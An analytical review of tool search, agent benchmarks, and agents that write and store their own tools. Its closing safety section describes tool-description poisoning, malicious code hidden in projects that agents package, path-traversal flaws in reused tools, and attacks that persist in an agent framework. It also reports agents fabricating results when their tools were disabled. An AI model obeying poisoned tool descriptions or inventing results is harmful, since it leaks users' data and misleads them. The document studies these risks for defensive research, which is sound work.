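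Larger catalogues are much harder to search. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) introduces ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,600 queries and 43,000 tools, and finds that systems that search ordinary documents well do poorly at finding tools. Training these systems on a separate set of over 200,000 tool searches improved them substantially, and the language models that relied on them completed 10 to 20 per cent more tasks.

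Microsoft used ToolRet to test its own tool search. The search reduced token use by more than 60 per cent with 50 tools and more than 97 per cent with 1,000. The next table shows the percentage of relevant tools that appeared in the top ten results for each of ToolRet's three categories. The reranker is a neural network that rescores the search results, which takes more computation.

| Method | Web | Code | Customised |
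|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 24.6 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| Microsoft's tool search | 46.0 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| Reranker | 45.9 | 38.2 | 49.4 |

Microsoft's method clearly beats BM25, but it misses more than half of the relevant tools. Microsoft took the figures for the other two methods from earlier work, so the conditions may have differed.

Anthropic reports better results for complete tasks. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained fewer points because it made fewer errors to begin with, but its errors still fell by 42 per cent, nearly as much as the 49 per cent fall for Opus 4. Anthropic sells the feature and does not state how many tasks or tools it used in the tests.

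An outside test of the same feature was much less favourable. *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search. Here's What Happened* (Gustin, 2025) describes a test in which Claude had 4,027 tools loaded and was given 25 simple tasks, such as sending an email. The search results included the right tool for 14 tasks (56 per cent) with pattern matching and 16 (64 per cent) with BM25. Gustin's company, Arcade, sells agent tools and software for running them, and the article ends by inviting readers to try Arcade's product.

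Arcade's sample is also small. With 16 successes in 25 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 80 per cent. The scoring was strict, counting `Youtube_SearchForVideos` as a failure when the expected tool was `Youtube_SearchVideos`. But the search also clearly failed when it missed Slack's tool for sending messages on a task that asked it to post a message on Slack. The test covered an early version with two keyword methods, and Anthropic also lets developers supply their own embedding search.

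Better descriptions help embedding search too. In tests by Gaurav and colleagues, the expected tools appeared in the top five results 48 per cent of the time with the original descriptions, and 60 per cent after a language model added likely uses. Adding BM25 lowered the top-five figure to 56 per cent but raised the top-ten figure from 68 to 72 per cent. The researchers used their own catalogue and wrote many of its descriptions, so other catalogues may give different results.

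Descriptions therefore influence which tools an agent gets to use. Any supplier, including a malicious one, can attract more calls by writing a description that matches more queries.

### Missing tools and distracting tools

An agent may fail a task because the search missed a tool it needed or because the model chose badly from the results. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using 150 tasks and a catalogue of 1,168 tools. In one condition, the model received about eight tools, including all those it needed. In the others, it received either the whole catalogue or 4 to 32 tools that an embedding search selected using the task's wording.

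The table gives the results for two of the four models, in per cent.

| Tools offered | Tasks with every needed tool on offer | MiniMax-M3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8, chosen by the researchers | 100 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| 4, chosen by search | 36.7 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| 8, chosen by search | 48.0 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| 16, chosen by search | 62.7 | 31.3 | 38.0 |
| 32, chosen by search | 75.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
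| All 1,168 | 100 | 36.0 | not tested |

MiniMax-M3 scored 20 points lower when eight tools chosen by search replaced the researchers' eight, because over half of the tasks then lacked a tool they needed. Across all four models, the drop from using search was 16 to 23 points. With the entire catalogue, MiniMax-M3 scored only 8 points lower than with the researchers' tools, which Kamiński and colleagues attribute to distraction. The size of this smaller drop is uncertain, because each score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way and no other model received the full catalogue.

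Only one of 1,905 attempts succeeded when a needed tool was missing. Search also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models, from 16.7 points with the chosen tools to 6.0 with four search results. This is because a stronger model cannot make up for a tool it doesn't have.

Loading all 1,168 tools worked about as well as the best search, but made the prompt 10 to 30 times longer. Anthropic's results seem to conflict with this, but they come from a different kind of search. Kamiński and colleagues searched once, using task wording from which they had deliberately removed tool names, while Anthropic's version lets the model write queries throughout the task. Kamiński and colleagues did not test model-written queries, which worked much better than searching with the user's words in the MCP-Zero experiments.

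### Benchmarks on real servers

Many recent benchmarks test models on working MCP servers. MCP-Bench has 28 servers with 257 tools, according to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026). MCP-Bench's tasks require an agent to identify the relevant tools, plan a sequence of calls and combine the results, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). Kamiński and colleagues describe LiveMCPBench as testing a broad range of tools with a fixed set of tasks.

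*MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks and reports a top score of 62.3 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.5. Scale AI publishes the benchmark's rankings. Another language model checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain. An answer passes if it earns at least three quarters of the available credit, so an agent can pass with part of the answer missing.

The Tool Decathlon, or Toolathlon, is a benchmark of 108 tasks covering 604 tools in 32 applications. It uses scripts written for each task to check the results. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2026) reports that the best model at publication, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 38.6 per cent of the tasks. By March 2026, the benchmark's rankings showed GPT-5.4 at 54.6 per cent.

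A typical Toolathlon task takes about 20 turns. If each turn succeeded or failed independently, completing 38.6 per cent of tasks would require about 95.3 per cent of turns to succeed, and completing 54.6 per cent would require about 97.0 per cent. A small improvement per turn can therefore produce a large improvement in completed tasks.

Qwen3.7-Max performed best of the 24 models in the main test by Kamiński and colleagues, published in July 2026. It solved 51.2 per cent of the 750 tasks in all three attempts, and 58.9 per cent on a single attempt. The only OpenAI and Anthropic models tested were smaller ones, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The average success rate across all models fell from 39 per cent on tasks needing one or two tools to 13 per cent on those needing five or more.

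These scores are probably too low. When people reviewed one model's results, they judged that half of the runs the software had marked as failures were acceptable.

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, because each benchmark has its own tasks and standard of success. The scores are also weak evidence of how well agents search large catalogues. In Kamiński and colleagues' main test, for example, the agent is always given the tools it needs along with a few distracting ones.

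### Tools that appear during a task

A tool can be new to an agent's prompt or new to the catalogue. MCP-Zero tests tools that are new to the prompt, since the model obtains their descriptions as it works, but every tool is in the catalogue from the start. Prime Video's marathon agent also received new tools during a session, but the demonstration included no success rate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the engineers said that agents struggle to choose a category when the categories overlap.

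The "Dynamic" in DynamicMCPBench refers to changing data. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated recorded calls on the live servers, only 33 per cent gave identical results. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different, such as newer search results. For the main test, they replayed stored replies so that every model faced the same conditions.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, change the tools, but only between runs. They studied the version histories of 515 servers and found that 54.6 per cent of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. They then used a language model to make similar changes to 123 servers with 1,272 tools. In one task, an agent has to find train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai, and the ticket tool gains a setting for the minimum price.

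On the changed servers, task performance fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools lowered performance substantially, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. Each task kept the same servers before and after the changes, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent can find a replacement tool elsewhere.

A catalogue can also list tools that no longer work. Every week for twelve weeks, Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 remote servers listed on Smithery, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent. An agent may therefore find the right tool and still be unable to use it.

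None of these benchmarks adds a tool to the catalogue after the agent has started work, the way the finance department added its converter. If the agent had searched for a converter five minutes earlier and found nothing, it would need a reason to search again. A change notice from the server could prompt another search, but only if the host passes the notice on to the model.

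## Agents that write their own tools

When a search finds no suitable tool, an agent that can run code may be able to write one. It can then throw the tool away or keep it for later tasks. Experiments with strong models suggest that writing a tool for the task at hand often helps. The evidence that keeping tools helps is weaker, partly because every stored tool makes the library harder to search.

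### From a missing tool to a stored one

Suppose an agent has to compare the revenues in 40 annual reports in PDF. Its only reading tool returns each page as plain text, so table columns run together. The agent searches its library for a table extractor, finds none and writes a specification for one. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) uses a tool-creation prompt with fields for a name, a description, the core logic, the inputs and the output format. Here, the inputs could be a file and a page number, and the output a list of rows.

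The agent writes a script, `extract_tables.py`, and tries it on one page. It adds up the extracted rows and compares the sum with the total printed in the report. The two match, so the agent saves the script with a short description, "Extract tables from a PDF page as rows of numbers". When the agent gets a similar job three months later, it finds the script by searching for "PDF tables" and reuses it.

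One of the new reports shows a loss of 1,250 as "(1,250)", the usual notation in accounting. The script returns a positive 1,250, an error the test missed because the test page contained no losses. If the agent compares the rows with the printed total again, it will find the error, correct the script and replace the stored version. If the agent skips this check because the script passed its test, the error will recur in every later task that includes a loss. Some person or program also has to delete the script once a better one exists.

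Keeping a tool saves tokens overall only if the agent uses it often enough. If writing, testing and describing the tool takes W tokens and each use saves S tokens, the net saving after n uses is nS − W. To take invented figures, if the extractor takes 18,000 tokens to make and saves 4,500 per report, it recovers those tokens after four reports. A script that fits only one company's layout may never be used that often. But a more general script takes longer to write and can fail in more ways, and the prompt in *Mem²Evolve* prioritises correctness on the current task over "premature generalization".

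### Voyager, CREATOR and CRAFT (2023)

Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote its skills as short programs and kept the ones that worked. A program for making a pickaxe could then call an earlier program for collecting wood. Minecraft makes it easy to check whether a program worked, because the game shows whether the agent has a pickaxe.

CREATOR and CRAFT wrote tools for reasoning problems. CREATOR separated designing a tool from using it on the problem at hand. CRAFT had GPT-4 write a collection of code snippets, then retrieved the ones that suited each new problem. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both systems' tools as typically short-lived. That seems a little inaccurate for CRAFT, which kept its snippets for use on later problems.

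### Live-SWE-agent

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a software-repair agent that could only run terminal commands. They changed its prompt to explain how to write a tool as a script, and after every step they prompted it to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent runs each script without a separate check first, then looks at the output and revises the script if necessary. The system discards all the scripts when the task ends.

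Many of these scripts make ordinary operations more informative. The standard editing command `sed` reports success even if the text it was meant to replace doesn't exist, so an agent can believe it has fixed a bug when the file is unchanged. The agent's own editing script prints a warning in that case. For a book-catalogue project, the agent wrote a script that displays library records stored in the MARC format in readable form.

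The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The table shows the percentage each model solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Without tool creation | With tool creation | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 75.4 | $0.56 | $0.68 |
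| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | $0.46 | $0.48 |

Four models gained between 3 and 5 points. But GPT-5-Nano, the weakest model that Xia and colleagues tried, scored 14 per cent with tool creation on a subset of 50 problems, down from 44 per cent without it, because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Xia and colleagues also tested the Claude 4.5 Sonnet version on the same subset with parts of the method removed. It solved 62 per cent of the problems without tool creation, 64 per cent with only the instructions at the start, and 76 per cent with the reminder after every step as well. Adding the reminder barely changed the number of tools the agent made (from 2.9 to 3.3 per problem), yet it accounted for six of the seven additional problems solved. Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads the agent to design tools that suit the problem better. Stopping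 to review its progress may also help the agent, whether or not it writes a tool. Testing a version with a reminder to reflect but no tool creation would have separated the two explanations.

The subset also exaggerates the benefit. Tool creation added 14 points there, but only 4.8 on the full 500 problems with the same model.

### Alita

Alita, a general assistant from 2025, keeps the tools it writes. At the start of a task, it compares what the task needs with what it can already do, and outlines any missing tools. It then searches the web for open-source code that might help, writes a script and runs it in an isolated software environment. If the script gives the expected result, Alita stores it as an MCP tool, which other agents can also use. This check can miss errors when the expected result is itself wrong. For example, an agent that misreads bracketed losses would also expect the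 wrong number from its table extractor.

Alita's best-known results come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and other tool use. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, it answered 72.7 per cent of the questions at the first attempt. With Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 87.27 per cent, but *Autogenesis* (2026) points out that this is a pass@3 score, which counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

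It is hard to tell how much of the 72.7 per cent comes from writing tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a different agent framework, but *Autogenesis* warns that systems tested on GAIA differ in their models, tools and budgets.

Tests with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, come closer to a fair comparison. Alita is built from an existing framework, which solved 36 of the 165 questions with this model. With the addition of tools that Alita had stored while running on stronger models, the framework solved 48. When GPT-4o-mini ran inside Alita and wrote its own tools during the task, it solved 72. The gain was three times as large as with the stored tools, although Alita also differs from the older framework in other ways.

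Alita had written the borrowed tools while answering the same GAIA questions, so a tool could contain much of the solution to a test question. On the hardest questions, the tools tripled the score, but only from one correct answer to three.

### UCT

Shen and colleagues' own system, UCT, adds a stricter check and a way to tidy the library. When the model requests a tool, the software searches the built-in and stored tools. If nothing fits, it issues a "build ticket" that summarises the need. A separate process then writes the tool and a test script, which keeps the debugging out of the main task's prompt. The code has to pass its tests in a sandbox, and a second model has to approve it. In the table-extraction example, the second model might flag that the tests omit negative numbers.

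UCT stores the approved code with its instructions, the software it depends on and its test results. Between tasks, another process merges similar tools and removes those that agents rarely use or that often fail. None of this changes the model's weights.

Shen and colleagues tested UCT on TRBench, a set of 959 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge, many with images. They chose problems that require tools, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on everyday questions. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking in per cent.

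| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools | 60.2 |
| Code interpreter with untested, single-use code | 49.2 |
| CREATOR | 67.5 |
| CRAFT | 69.1 |
| UCT without merging and deletion | 77.3 |
| UCT | 83.2 |

The step that merges and deletes tools added 5.9 points. This is the closest result to a test of reuse, but the version without that step still stores its tools. The figure therefore measures the benefit of tidying the library, and the benefit of having a library at all remains unknown.

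Shen and colleagues also report that a version without the reviewing model scored 69.1 per cent. Its scores in mathematics, in science and overall match CRAFT's to the second decimal place. These figures may be CRAFT's results repeated by mistake, so they are poor evidence for the reviewing model's value.

Agents reused the tools heavily. Of the 207 tools in the library, they used 93.1 per cent at least once during the test and 77.1 per cent at least ten times, which implies at least about 1,600 uses. But Shen and colleagues had built the library before the test, from a very large collection of questions from the internet. TRBench draws its questions from public benchmarks, so some of them, or similar ones, may have been in that collection.

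### Is it the tool or the extra work?

An agent that writes tools also takes additional steps, receives more feedback and has more chances to notice a mistake. A sceptic could say that the same effort spent on a second attempt would have helped as much. Alita's own scores show how much repeated attempts can matter. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counting the best of three attempts instead of the first raised its score from 72.7 to 86.1 per cent. (A real user would still have to work out which of the three answers was right.)

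Extra computation cannot explain all of the gains from self-written tools. GPT-5's solve rate was 3.4 points higher in Live-SWE-agent at a slightly lower cost per problem, perhaps because one call to a custom script replaced several terminal commands. On TRBench, the plain code interpreter also gave the model additional steps and feedback, but accuracy fell by 11 points.

The other half of the objection, that most of the improvement comes from one-off code, is harder to answer. Live-SWE-agent improved four models without carrying any tool from one task to the next. CREATOR, which Shen and colleagues describe as a one-off method, gained 7 points over the model without tools. UCT gained a further 16 points, but it also had stricter tests, a reviewer and a library prepared in advance, and any of these could explain the further gain.

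A direct test of whether storing tools helps would run two versions of UCT, with the same token budget, on problems unrelated to those used to build its library. One version could use the stored tools, and the other would have to write each tool again with the same tests and reviewer. If the first version did better, the advantage would come from keeping the tools. The comparisons above change several of these conditions at once, so they are much stronger evidence that writing tools helps than that storing them does.

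### Practising with invented tools

Some systems invent tools only as training material. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning. One copy, the generator, writes a user's request, descriptions of one or more imaginary tools, and the correct call. The other, the solver, has to produce that call. For example, the generator might describe a tool called `extract_tables` and ask for the table on page 12 of a report. No code exists behind the description, so the software compares the solver's call with the generator's.

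The generator earns most for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. The solver tries each task eight times, and p is the fraction of attempts that match the generator's answer. If p lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the difficulty reward is 1. If no attempt matches, the reward is 0, since the task may be impossible. In the remaining cases it is

r = exp(−(p − b)² / (2 × 0.12²))

where b is the nearer limit, 0.25 or 0.75. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.58, and one that it always gets right earns 0.11. Other rewards check the format, make sure the call fits the tool's description and score how well the call answers the request.

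Once trained, the generator writes 10,000 tasks, and the software selects 2,000 of them for the solver to practise on. The whole process runs three times. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on five tool-calling benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 47.8 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent when it trained on the best of four existing training sets. The larger Qwen2.5-3B gained only 4.5 points.

When Acikgoz and colleagues stopped training the generator and only prompted it for tasks, the smaller model's score was 6.2 points lower. Tasks that adapt as the solver improves therefore seem to help. This experiment doesn't test reuse, because Tool-R0 keeps no library and stores what it learns in the weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the software around a model as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights.

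### Written skills

An agent can also store a method as text in a skill, which is a folder with a file of instructions, usually called `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. The agent first sees the skill's name and a short description, and loads the rest if it seems useful. A skill for reading annual reports could contain a script, `extract_tables.py`, and written advice, such as which of two revenue figures to use when a company reports both.

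*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software engineering. Each task has a script that checks the result. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7 points), where the models probably already knew more of the methods.

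For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task. The table compares the success rates in per cent. The middle column is derived from the differences they report.

| Agent and model | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
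| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined the records of these runs and found several causes. Sometimes the agent didn't find the skill it had written. Writing skills also took effort away from the task. Some of the skills the agent did use contained confident mistakes. For example, if a model wrongly treats brackets in annual reports as marking estimates, writing this down as a rule will make the error more consistent.

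The result counts against tool-writing agents less than it first appears to. SkillsBench's agents wrote their skills before trying the task, whereas Live-SWE-agent's models wrote tools after running into a difficulty. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that SkillsBench's agents wrote each skill for one known task and used it immediately, so the test does not show whether a skill would be useful later. The people who wrote skills could also draw on professional experience and existing public collections, while the model had to rely largely on what it already knew.

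The size of the loss is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points for model-written skills on SkillsBench, apparently from an earlier version of the benchmark. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the benchmark's tasks have since changed, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Model-written skills did not help on average in either set of results.

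Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, question whether human-curated skills represent ordinary use. They cite a SkillsBench task in which the agent must find the days when rivers flooded. The task's three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and contain code for counting the days, which together is almost a solution. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained answers or the commands of the reference solution, but a skill can pass that check and still fit one task unusually closely.

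### What happens as the library grows

Liu and colleagues tested how skills perform in less ideal conditions. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks, making the right skills increasingly hard to access. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's success rate.

| Skills available | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| The curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 |
| The curated skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2 |
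| The curated skills among distractors, five skills in total | 43.5 |
| Five skills found by searching the whole collection, curated skills included | 40.1 |
| The same search without the curated skills | 38.4 |
| No skills | 35.4 |

Adding a few distractors lowered the agent's score by almost 8 points, although all the right skills were still available. The agent loaded all the curated skills in 49 per cent of its runs when there were no distractors, but in only 31 per cent when there were. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites similar findings from other work on large skill libraries, where failures came from choosing the wrong skills as well as from the length of the prompt.

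Without the curated skills, Claude still did slightly better than with no skills, but two other models did slightly worse, with Kimi K2.5 falling from 21.8 to 19.8 per cent and Qwen3.5 from 20.5 to 19.7. These differences are small, but Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models waste effort on irrelevant instructions that a stronger model would ignore.

Search can also miss skills the agent needs. Even in Liu and colleagues' best set-up, where the agent wrote and revised its own queries, the top five results contained only 65.5 per cent of the curated skills. An agent that adds to its own library can make this worse. If it searches for "read financial statements" and fails to find its table extractor, it may write a new one. After a few such failures, a search for tables may return five versions of the same script and leave out the currency converter that the task also needs. Those versions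 may include the old one with the bracket error, or one with a security flaw.

UCT merges and deletes tools to prevent such clutter, and the 5.9 points this added suggest that it works to some extent. However, a rule that deletes tools based on recent use would also remove some that are rarely used but still needed, such as a script that prepares a company's year-end accounts.

Another remedy is to have the agent rewrite the skills it retrieves. Liu and colleagues had the agent examine the skills, try them out and adapt them to the task before starting work. This recovered much of the lost performance when the search had found relevant skills, and helped less when it had not. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark with no curated skills, searching and rewriting together raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent. Adapting skills in this way is close to writing a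 new tool for each task, though the agent still starts from the library.

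## Safety experiments on tools that agents adopt or write

A stored tool can pass its tests and still be unsafe. The table extractor's bracket error only produced a wrong figure, but other flaws let an outsider overwrite files or see private data. A tool from the internet may also contain malicious code. In experiments with models from 2024 and 2025, agents often missed both kinds of problem when nobody told them to look. Some defences help considerably, but they can also block harmless work.

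### A harmless task, then a hostile one

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on 25 pairs of tasks. The agent follows the design of Alita, the assistant that stores its scripts as MCP tools. The first task in each pair is harmless, and the agent may write a tool for it. The second is similar but contains a trap, and the agent can reuse any tool it wrote for the first. Each pair targets a different known type of software vulnerability.

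In one pair, the user first asks the agent to extract the contents of an archive, a bundle of files packed into one. The agent writes `extract_tar_contents`, which calls a standard Python function without checking the file paths recorded in the archive. The tool works correctly with ordinary archives. The user then supplies another archive, in which one file's path leads out of the chosen folder to the system's list of user accounts. The agent reuses the tool, which writes the file to that path. Programmers call this flaw path traversal.

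In another pair, the agent writes a tool that checks whether a web address belongs to a given site, but the tool only tests whether the address ends with the site's name. It therefore accepts `malicious_example.com` as part of `example.com`, and the agent later uses this answer to decide where to send visitors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each run of the second task was unsafe and, if so, why. Either the stored tool was flawed, or the agent used a sound tool unsafely, typically by leaving out a check between steps. For each model, the table shows the percentage of the 25 cases that were unsafe.

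| Model | Unsafe in total | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 48 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68 | 28 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68 | 48 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 28 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 24 | 32 |
| Average | 65.5 | 34.5 | 31.0 |

The paper's introduction reports "over 76%" for agents built on leading models, but 76 per cent is the result for the worst model. The test is also too small to rank the models. The best and worst models differ by five cases, and the true rate for a model that scored 68 per cent could plausibly be from about 48 to 83 per cent.

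The judge seems reliable enough for the overall finding. Human judges assessed all 25 cases for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, and their agreement with Gemini, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 and 0.82. (Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree.)

In almost half of the unsafe cases, the stored tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. Shao and colleagues did not run the second tasks with an empty library, so their results don't show how much stored tools add to the risk. An agent that wrote a new extractor for the hostile archive might well have called the same Python function.

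### A suitable tool in the wrong place

A tool can also work correctly in its first task but cause harm in the next. Shao and colleagues wrote five more pairs of tasks to show this and described how a GPT-4.1 agent handled some of them.

In one pair of tasks, the agent first has to remove personal details from a customer database. It writes a tool that finds columns with labels such as "name" and "phone". It then reuses the tool on medical records before they go to a commercial team. The tool leaves in each patient's age and postal code, which together can be enough to identify someone.

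In another pair, the agent writes a tool that makes two folders identical, partly by deleting files that exist in only one. The user then asks it to update a single settings file on a live system. The agent chooses the same tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder.

Scanning the code would not reveal a problem with the folder tool, because deleting extra files is what the first user asked for. The flaw appears only when the agent reuses the tool for a different request. These cases are demonstrations, and the paper gives no failure rates for them. The wording of the medical task also encourages the mistake, since the user mentions a tight deadline and asks the agent to use its existing data-processing capabilities.

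### Adopting code from outside

An agent can also turn someone else's code into a tool. Shao and colleagues tested whether agents notice malicious code hidden in it. They had a language model insert such code as inconspicuously as possible into the files of eight popular open-source projects, including the protein-folding program AlphaFold, which produced 371 altered samples. Each model under test received a whole project as a single text and had to package it as an MCP tool. The next table shows how often each model refused.

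| Model | Refused (%) | Refused, out of 371 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.28 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.85 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.70 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.16 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 1 |

The scoring was, if anything, lenient. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked whether the model had identified a security issue or built any protection into the tool, so an unrelated precaution could apparently count as a refusal.

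But the instructions made detection unlikely. A model that followed them would rely mainly on the project's readme (its introductory file) and use the code only for reference, so it would have little reason to study the harmful lines.

When the researchers added an instruction to refuse unsafe projects, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 68.5 per cent. These models could therefore detect much of the malicious code, but by default they treated projects as safe. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate rose noticeably less, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its weaker code analysis.

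Adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt takes almost no extra compute, but the experiment doesn't show how much useful software the warning would block. Every project in the test contained malicious code, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. Even with the warning, both models packaged nearly a third of the projects.

Shao and colleagues also gave agents 30 tasks that required tools, but disabled the tools. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 60.0 per cent of the tasks, and in 70.0 per cent when it also had a memory of about 1,300 plans from earlier tasks. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, the rate rose from 63.3 to 73.3 per cent with the memory. These increases amount to only three extra tasks per model, so the memory's effect is uncertain. The high rates without the memory are consistent with the OpenAgent experiments, in which models invented distances after a tool had failed.

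### Harmful instructions in a tool's description

Tool poisoning means hiding harmful instructions or code in a tool or its description. The altered projects contained malicious code, but an attacker can also do harm with a description alone, because it appears in the same prompt as the model's real instructions. For example, an attacker could add an instruction to the currency converter's description to include confidential details from other documents in every conversion request. A user who sees only the tool's name and the converted amount would notice nothing wrong.

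Poisoned descriptions can work very well, according to earlier research summarised in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). In one set of tests, these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 100 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues do not say how many attempts that figure covers, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Another study they summarise found that stronger models were more susceptible to descriptions that manipulate which tool they choose, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably.

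They also report that existing defences failed in the GPT-4o-mini tests because they protected the wrong channel. For instance, a filter that inspects a tool's replies would not check its description.

Scanning the descriptions themselves is an obvious remedy, but neither this work nor the experiments by Shao and colleagues measured how well it would work. Scanning would probably cause some false alarms, because legitimate descriptions also contain instructions, such as a request to look up a customer's number before calling the tool. AutoGuard's comparison of versions would detect a description that someone altered after approval, but not one that was poisoned from the start.

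### How a library can become more dangerous

Lin and colleagues describe three processes by which a growing collection of tools can make an agent less safe.

An agent may adopt a harmful tool and keep it. Suppose the expense agent downloads a receipt scanner that reads receipts accurately but also sends copies to a stranger. Because the scanner works, the agent keeps choosing it and may build other tools that depend on it. If the agent discarded its tools after each task, the leak would end with the first expense report.

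An agent may also drop a safety tool because it slows the work. A script that checks a supplier's bank details before each payment takes time and occasionally blocks a valid payment. If the system ranks its tools by speed and completed tasks, a payment script without the check will score better. The system then drops the check from its tool library, although nobody decided to remove it.

Finally, tools that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A file reader does no harm if the contents stay inside the company, and an email sender does no harm if the messages contain nothing private, so a manager reviewing them one at a time could reasonably approve both. But an agent with both tools can send the payroll file to an outsider, and might do so if it mistakes an instruction in an incoming email for part of its task.

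The danger here comes from data moving between the tools, so limiting that movement would be more useful than banning either tool. For example, once the agent has read a confidential file, the software could let it email only colleagues until a person approves other recipients. The same limit could cover a messaging tool that the agent gains later, provided the software recognises that the tool can send data out.

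The evidence for the three processes is uneven. Experiments by Shao and colleagues support the first half of the first process, since the models they tested packaged most of the malicious projects. The evidence that harmful additions then persist comes from a case study of Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-modification. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes and report that all 40 persisted, although its security scanner blocked one. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the blocked attack also got in by another route. The attacks were not limited to tools, and the result may not apply to other frameworks.

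The claim that agents could lose safety tools rests on argument rather than experiment. Lin and colleagues cite the misevolution experiments in support, but agents never removed tools in that work's tool experiments. The nearest practical example is UCT, which deletes rarely used tools and so could delete a script for restoring lost data. UCT also counts against the claim by Lin and colleagues that libraries have no natural way to get rid of a dangerous tool, although a malicious tool that worked well would survive UCT's clean-up.

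ToolEmu, a testing framework, has been cited as evidence about the risk of combining safe tools. In its tests, even the safest agent produced potentially severe failures 23.9 per cent of the time. This suggests that agents with several tools often do harm, but the figure is a failure rate for whole tasks, so it does not show how often a combination of tools was responsible.

Lin and colleagues also divide self-modifying agents into 25 combinations of component and development stage, and rate 17 of them as having no effective defence. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements.

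### Checking code before storing it

Shao and colleagues propose, but did not test, two checks for tools that an agent writes. Static analysis, in which software examines code without running it, would look for flaws before the agent stores a tool. A language model would then reassess the tool each time the agent was about to use it in a new setting. The second check might have stopped the agent from using the folder tool on the live system.

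Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the first check in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. Their system, EVOLVE, protects an agent by writing small programs that recognise dangerous actions. It keeps these programs for later use, so they are also self-written tools and can have flaws of their own.

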